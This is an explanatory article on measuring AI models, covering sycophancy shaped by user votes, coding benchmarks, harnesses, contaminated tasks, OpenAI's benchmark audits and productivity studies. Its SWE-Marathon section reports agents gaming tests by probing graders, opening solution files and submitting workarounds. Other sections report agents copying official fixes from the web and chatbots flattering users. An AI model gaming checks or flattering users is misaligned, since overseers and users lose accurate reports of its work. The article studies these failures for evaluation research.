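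In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one did. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but no vote on a single answer could have revealed it.

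Two other studies suggest that users' preference for agreement has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions, or none, and had about 400 people discuss policy with it or get feedback on emails. Compared with the model given no instructions, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored lower for respect and satisfaction, but the two versions told to be sycophantic did not score significantly higher. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either.

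Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the strongest evidence against the usual fears about sycophantic chatbots. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected AI advice to drive such people further apart.

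A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots. A chatbot can also give an investor facts she had overlooked, and choices converged more when it stated more facts, whereas in a quarrel it has only one side's account.

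Together, the studies suggest that people dislike a chatbot much less agreeable than they are used to, but don't always want a more agreeable one. Votes might therefore stop rewarding extra flattery at some point. However, a model told to flatter probably does so more crudely than one trained on millions of votes, which can learn the kinds of agreement that people don't recognise as flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on problem-solving, users largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected a chatbot's answers.

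### What users valued in GPT-4o

Optimising for votes can also make a model warmer, clearer and more pleasant to use, and many people missed those qualities when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable". Users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had reasons beyond its flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, such as companionship. Others complained that OpenAI had disrupted work they had carefully built around it, or had taken away a choice they were paying for. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified nearly 10% as mainly about users' rights and the governance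 of AI. People who join a campaign are not typical users, so these figures don't show how common the objections were among users in general.

Some users value a chatbot's validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people used ChatGPT as an accessible source of emotional support, while others stopped trusting its feedback because it would praise anything.

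OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure probably understates its appeal, since most users didn't have a subscription that included it. The company also said feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm.

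### Keeping the gains without the sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to give votes less weight. In Meta's experiment, the lower weight on hearts produced about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness seen with the higher weight. But "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as in the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they had not yet tried this.

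Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. It replaces the reward r with

r − λA

on prompts where the user is mistaken, where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, setting λ to 0.2 would exactly cancel the voters' bias and keep the model's rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that, with the right λ, this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from rising. Other rewards, such as those for clarity, stay in place.

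They have not trained a model this way, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. A is hard to measure because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model can endorse that belief through what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The method also requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is much easier for trivia questions than for questions about a user's marriage.

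Developers can also change a model's instructions without retraining it. Naveed and Fain repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. The model was 60% accurate with no special instructions and 82% accurate when told to put accuracy first. But users found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, so a developer who chose between the two by votes might well have rejected it.

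It may be better to adjust warmth separately from agreement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on either. This supports OpenAI's decision to offer controls for tone. The warmer style also didn't significantly raise ratings of quality, which suggests that friendliness alone won't fully make up for the approval a model loses by disagreeing.

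OpenAI still trains on user feedback, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked staff in December 2025 to make better use of it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances feedback "with expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing" to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

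Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models. But the average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, which clearly favoured arguments for whatever the user was already inclined to do.

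## How coding and agent benchmarks score a model, and how they fail

As an optimisation target, software tests avoid many of the problems of preference votes. For example, flattery doesn't affect whether a code change passes. But correct work can fail a test, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the job.

### One task from start to finish

One SWE-bench task comes from a bug report for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django checks new usernames against a pattern of permitted characters, but it accepted names that ended with a line break. The pattern ended with a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the position just before a final line break. The project fixed the bug by replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the end.

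The agent receives the report and Django's code as it was before the fix. It has to find the pattern, change it and return the edited code. Finding the right place can be hard because the average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the original fixes changed an average of 33 lines.

Grading software then runs two sets of tests, which the agent has not seen:

- Tests that failed on the old code and passed after the original fix. For this bug, such a test would submit a name ending in a line break and expect Django to refuse it.
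- Tests that passed both before and after the original fix. They check that the agent hasn't broken anything else, for example by making Django refuse ordinary names. The median task has 51 of these.

The agent's score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes. A change that fixes the bug but breaks an unrelated feature therefore scores zero, the same as making no change.

Jimenez and colleagues took these tests from the projects themselves. They looked for accepted code changes that had resolved a reported issue and had also edited the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and kept the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This let them build thousands of realistic tasks automatically. But the projects' programmers had written the tests to check their own fix, not to judge other ways of fixing the same bug.

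### Why developers train on tests

Tests are useful for training for the same reasons they are useful for measurement. Running them costs far less than paying an engineer to review the code, and the same code normally gets the same result each time. A developer can have a model attempt a task many times and use the test results as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the model gets no extra reward for a charming response.

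A single pass or fail is a crude reward, though, because it doesn't show which of several failed attempts came closest. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, can also measure partial progress. An agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite, and the agent has six hours for each. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, but the share of tests passed can also be used as a score. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version with 50 tasks, recommends this kind of task for training because the many small checks provide a much more detailed reward.

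Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work on the command line, and its grader checks the state of the computer when the agent has finished. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score on version 2.1, 83.4%, in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI. It scored 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness designed to work with any model. The benchmark changes quickly as models improve. By November, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* was using version 4.1, which has 66 tasks, so the June scores can't be used to predict how a model would do on the current version.

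### The same model in different harnesses

The two scores for GPT-5.5 suggest that the software around a model, called a harness, can affect its results a good deal. The harness determines which tools the model has, what instructions it receives, and how much of its earlier work remains available to it. In September 2026, Arena and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested how much the harness affects results, using 21 combinations of seven models and three harnesses.

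According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean account of the study, the researchers tested three harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi, a minimal open-source program. They drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Lite, the smaller and more self-contained subset of SWE-bench, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every combination of model and harness attempted each task three times, with a limit of 100 turns per attempt. To compare costs fairly, they applied the same price list to all of them.

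Success rates barely changed from one harness to another, but the cost of similar results varied by up to a factor of five. For example, Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of the tasks in all three harnesses, but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) attributes part of the difference to Claude Code's first message to the model, which contains ten times as much text.

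Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest difference in success rates. For a model that passes half of them, the 95% interval could be as wide as ±18 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a larger test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked. It also repeats runs with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary by chance. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks some of the models passed, with commas separating repeat runs.

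| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

No harness was best for every model. At the median, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. One real exception was a Qwen model that scored 8 to 9 points lower on the easier tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. A developer who tested only that model would wrongly conclude that OpenCode was worse in general.

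*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) also found that models did not clearly perform better on average in their own company's harness. On 80 private tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 passed 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one.

Other research reaches the opposite conclusion. *How good is your harness?* estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness yields about as large a gain as picking the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. How much the harness matters probably depends on which harnesses and models researchers compare. Including a badly connected harness, for example, makes the choice of harness look very important. Liu and Han describe an earlier study in which one harness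 scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

Better models may also need less help from the harness. Scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) show Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaining 11 points on SWE-bench Verified when it moved from the minimal mini-SWE-agent to its maker's harness, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro gained only 2. These scores come from different sources and may reflect other set-up differences. But Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern when varying the parts of a single harness. A planning step made weaker models more accurate, but mainly saved money for stronger ones. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using a command line, while the others did well with the command line alone, at much lower cost.

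### Effort, time and repeated attempts

Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before acting. Higher effort uses more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. The Arena study used the high setting in every harness, but each harness defines "high" differently, so the conditions still weren't identical.

Time limits affect scores too. In Arjmandi's experiment, 22 of the 81 runs that timed out had already produced a change that passed the tests. A benchmark that counts every timeout as a failure would have scored those 22 zero. That may be right if users have to wait for the agent to stop, but it measures something different from whether the agent can fix the code.

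The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. If an agent has probability p of solving a task each time, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt scores 50% on average, but 87.5% if at least one success in three attempts is enough. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest scores 50% either way. A score for the best of several attempts therefore means little without the average. It also matters whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded, since users normally don't have the benchmark's hidden tests.

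Averaging several attempts reduces noise, which is why Artificial Analysis reports the mean of three attempts. Many published comparisons rely on one run each. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on the agent. Their own design needed about 445 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between harnesses.

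### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon used the new set as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

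*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

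The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that other correct solutions might not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features the task never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test works. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that indicate what kind of value a variable should hold. If the code declared that `a` was text, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

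The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The project's new tests load that function by name, though nothing in the user's complaint indicates that the name matters. An agent might solve the problem without a separate function, or call its function `read_type_hint`. The diagrams would then be correct, but the test file would stop with an error before checking any of them.

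A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite flaw. The original code change fixed three bugs in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

These flaws matter more in training than in measurement. A developer who rewarded a model for passing such tasks would discourage correct fixes and encourage the model to guess names or add features nobody requested. ProgramBench avoids the naming problem because its tests check only what the finished program does.

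The audit covered only tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the 500. OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, which is where one would look for tests weak enough to pass incorrect fixes.

### Models that remember the answer

The audit's other main finding was contamination. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects whose code and release notes are widely available online, so a model's training data may have included the official fix. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers had judged almost impossible. One task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

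OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5 had the official fix, so a second model checked in strong cases that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only the ID number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the bug report, the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

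The examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks this affected or how much it raised scores. A rough calculation suggests that flawed tasks can no longer be treated as automatic failures. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%. But in Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 93% of 492 tasks in Claude Code, without internet access. It failed at most 34, so even if all of those and the eight tasks left out of the tests were flawed, it solved at least 40 of the 82. The score doesn't show whether the model remembered the fixes or has become very good at guessing what a project's programmers would do.

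Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but still reported the affected scores.

### The replacement fails its own audit

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

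OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, which covered all 731 public tasks in three steps:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code and run the tests, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a careful programmer could work out. A researcher then reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4%, to be broken.
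3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before consulting the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and task descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Broken tasks can therefore lower a model's score or raise it, so adding the broken share back would not correct it. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that level a model fails about 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken.

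OpenAI's audits invite suspicion because its models compete on these benchmarks, which gives the company an interest in which tasks count. Its first audit examined only tasks that one of its own models had often failed, and dropping them would tend to raise that model's score. A developer can also benefit when people stop using a benchmark on which a rival leads.

The evidence that many tasks are flawed is still strong. Anyone can check the Pylint and SymPy examples, and OpenAI had little to gain by criticising a benchmark it had created. In the second audit, the outside engineers found more broken tasks than OpenAI's agents. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit. Without those verdicts, Scale AI and rival developers can't challenge individual decisions, and nobody else can recalculate the rankings with the broken tasks removed to see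 who would gain.

### Passing without doing the work

An agent with tools has more ways to cheat than a chatbot, because it can search the computer and sometimes the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code. A user might be happy for an agent to find an existing fix, but the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can write one, so Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the network.

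The best measurements of deliberate cheating come from a benchmark of much longer tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler or building a copy of Slack. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 attempts. No combination solved more than 30%.

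A language model then read the record of each attempt and scored it for signs of reward hacking on a scale from 0 (honest work) to 1. A score of 0.3 meant the agent had taken a first step towards cheating, such as opening a file of solutions or probing the grading software. A score of 0.85 meant the finished work contained a deliberate workaround for the tests. By this measure, agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts and submitted a cheat in 10.2%.

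Cheating rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26.0% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two models could therefore get the same score on a less well-protected benchmark even if one cheated far more often than the other.

None of the 132 submitted cheats earned any reward. Before releasing each task, Desai and colleagues had used a dedicated agent to look for ways to pass it without doing the work. During the attempts, software blocked forbidden network access and watched for tampering. On tasks such as the Slack copy, another AI agent also tried out the finished program, because ordinary tests can't easily judge whether an interface works well.

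This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the defences always work. With no successes in 132 tries, the true success rate could still be about 2% if the tries were independent. Both the defences and the language model reading the records could have missed a cheat that left no trace, such as code tailored to the tests the agent was allowed to see. Rare successes matter more in training, because the model can make many attempts and reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes. Other benchmarks are often easier to cheat. Desai and colleagues cite research that found more than 15% of the tasks in five major command-line benchmarks had checks that an agent could exploit.

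Harder checks also cost more. An attempt at a SWE-Marathon task used 27 million tokens on average, and some attempts cost hundreds of dollars. A full evaluation costs tens of thousands of dollars. Desai and colleagues recommend the benchmark for occasional tests of the best models, not for everyday development. A developer who needs a daily score will probably rely on a shorter, less secure benchmark.

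### Private tasks and published audits

Keeping the tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write from scratch and don't publish. Its GDPval works this way, and trained reviewers grade the answers, which takes far more labour than running tests. Arjmandi's tasks are also private, but the grading code and summary results are public. Testers can also keep adding new tasks. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues suggested using bug reports written after a model's training had ended. Each new set avoids contamination only for models trained before it came out, so testers have to keep adding more.

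Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find broken tests. Ganhotra gives the example of Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had built or checked the tasks. The improvement may be real, but a buyer cannot check it independently.

Better checking before release would remove many flaws. For its version of ProgramBench, Vetto has AI agents inspect each task for leaks and bad tests, other agents repair what they find, and people decide the difficult cases. It also has agents try to cheat. Much of this was too expensive to do at scale a few years ago, and OpenAI also says better models made its second audit practical. The people who build a benchmark and the AI that checks it can still miss the same flaws, so some outside review remains useful.

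Ganhotra proposes a simple rule: no leaderboard without an audit trail. Anyone who publishes a score should also publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests impose but the task descriptions leave out
- what the benchmark's makers did to prevent and detect leaks
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

For SWE-bench Verified, the second score would show how much of a model's lead comes from tasks like the Pylint one. The research on harnesses suggests also reporting the harness, effort setting, cost, and results of at least one repeat run.

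Publishing everything about a private benchmark would spoil it, since explaining why a test is unfair can reveal its contents. An independent auditor could see the private tasks and publish only the totals, while the makers released the details of old tasks as they retired them. Developers would have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting a competitor. Artificial Analysis already does part of this job by reporting cheating. It gives zero to attempts that would have passed but broke the rules, and publishes how often each agent made such attempts on FrontierCode, a benchmark that also assesses whether maintainers would want to keep the code.

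## Whether a passed test means useful work

Suppose an agent fixes the calendar program that loses meetings on 29 February, and every test passes. For anyone to benefit, the fix also has to be correct in cases the tests don't cover, and the people who maintain the calendar have to accept it. Checking it has to take them less time than writing it themselves. The bug also has to be worth fixing, which it may not be if nobody uses that part of the program. Researchers have studied each of these conditions, but with different people, tasks and models, so the results can't be combined into a single figure.

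### What maintainers accept

Mergeability is whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change into their codebase. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted at the time. METR mixed these in with the models' changes and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one.

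The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. On average, they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their test scores.

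Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The models passed the tests on an average of 56% of the 95 tasks, so the maintainers would have merged their changes on about 21%. That is 37% of the changes that passed, a little over half the merge rate for human fixes.

Maintainers rejected some changes for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other rejections were more serious: the change had passed the tests but hadn't fixed the reported problem, or it had broken other code. The maintainers also saw differences between models that the test scores didn't reflect. Claude Opus 4 passed 60 tasks, GPT-5 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code much worse than the Claude models', and Sonnet 4.5's better than Opus 4's.

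The tests seemed to make fewer mistakes in the other direction, where they reject a valid fix. The maintainers in METR's study looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found this mistake in only one. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more tests that were too strict, but it examined tasks that a strong model kept failing.

The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the models. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the original fixes. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and newer models may already do better. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much work maintainers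 would accept, but the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

### FrontierCode

A model developer can't ask maintainers to review every new version of a model. FrontierCode turns maintainers' standards into a benchmark that developers can use repeatedly. Cognition, which makes the benchmark and also sells a coding agent called Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for it based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

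Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria that a good change should meet. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise the score combines all the criteria, some weighted more than others. Suppose a change meets two criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses a non-blocking one with a weight of 1. A weighted average would give it 5/6, or 83%. Because of this partial credit, a model's average score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge.

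Many of the criteria concern things the request leaves out. For example, a user may report a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. Other criteria check whether the agent reuses existing code or writes tests that would catch a bug. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, because the task writers or Cognition's reviewers found something to improve.

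| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria, and separates the models much more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one. The 2.7-point gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 132 tasks.

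Developers already advertise mergeability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports results on FrontierCode 1.1. According to a footnote, OpenAI gave the model extra instructions for this benchmark, telling it to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary complexity, with the stated goal of "clean, mergeable code." OpenAI says that it didn't tune these instructions to the benchmark and that its coding product uses similar ones. If so, the score is a fair guide for people who use that product, but less so for people who give the model other instructions.

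Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark's results. It builds Devin on other companies' models, including GPT-6 Astra, and showing that models still fall short helps make the case for a product built around them. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check whether the rubrics are reasonable. The rubrics also reflect their writers' standards, which can vary even within a project. METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted.

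### Whether developers save time

Even a mergeable change may not save time if writing the instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its work take as long as doing the job. METR tested this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. As Willison described it, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected to finish most of the tasks within an hour or two.

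Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, overestimating its benefit by 40 percentage points on average. At the time, the best models could solve about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began the previous August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

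METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI cuts one task from 20 hours to 2 and makes no difference to four others that take 5 hours each. The total falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

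METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that its new estimates are more likely too low than too high. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also allow some developers to use AI and not others, instead of deciding task by task. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI for the whole trial.

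The first trial shows why asking people how useful a model is can mislead. The developers were experts on their own code and had just finished the work, yet on average they were wrong about whether AI had helped or slowed them down. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Chatbot users who press thumbs up usually know less than these developers did.

However, the 40-point figure comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools, so one can't simply subtract it from any claim about productivity. The developers who refused to give up AI for $50 an hour must have got something from it. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. AI may spare people effort even when it doesn't save them time.

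### Whether the result was worth having

People can also save time on work that hardly matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on how METR phrased the question.

METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the gain in speed looks enormous, but the dashboard may contribute little to the project. As AI makes such tasks quicker, people do more of them. AI can also let people do valuable work they couldn't do before, which a question about speed wouldn't capture.

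The answers about value are still self-reports, and the sample is far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change.

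Counting finished code has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, but some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, whereas METR's maintainers often rejected AI-written code for poor quality or unnecessary length.

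### GDPval

Most people don't write software, and few other jobs have automatic tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure a much wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, in 44 occupations from nursing to film editing. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

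GDPval has experts compare a model's work with that of another professional in their occupation, without labels showing which is which. This combines a benchmark's fixed tasks with pairwise votes like Arena's. The experts had the source files and spent over an hour on the average comparison.

Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and appearance still affects the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the first models tested, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Its strengths were layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including how its documents looked, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Good formatting matters more in a client's presentation than in most chats, so a benchmark for office work ought to reward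 some of this preference for appearance.

A win rate also counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They judged about 3% of these losses catastrophic, for example because the model had insulted a customer or recommended fraud. Someone deciding whether to use a model unsupervised might care more about that 3% than the overall win rate.

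Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time the models would save. Suppose a professional lets the model try a task once, checks the result, and does the whole job personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to review its work, H is the professional's time to do the task alone, and w is the model's win rate. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. The table shows how many times faster this is than working without AI.

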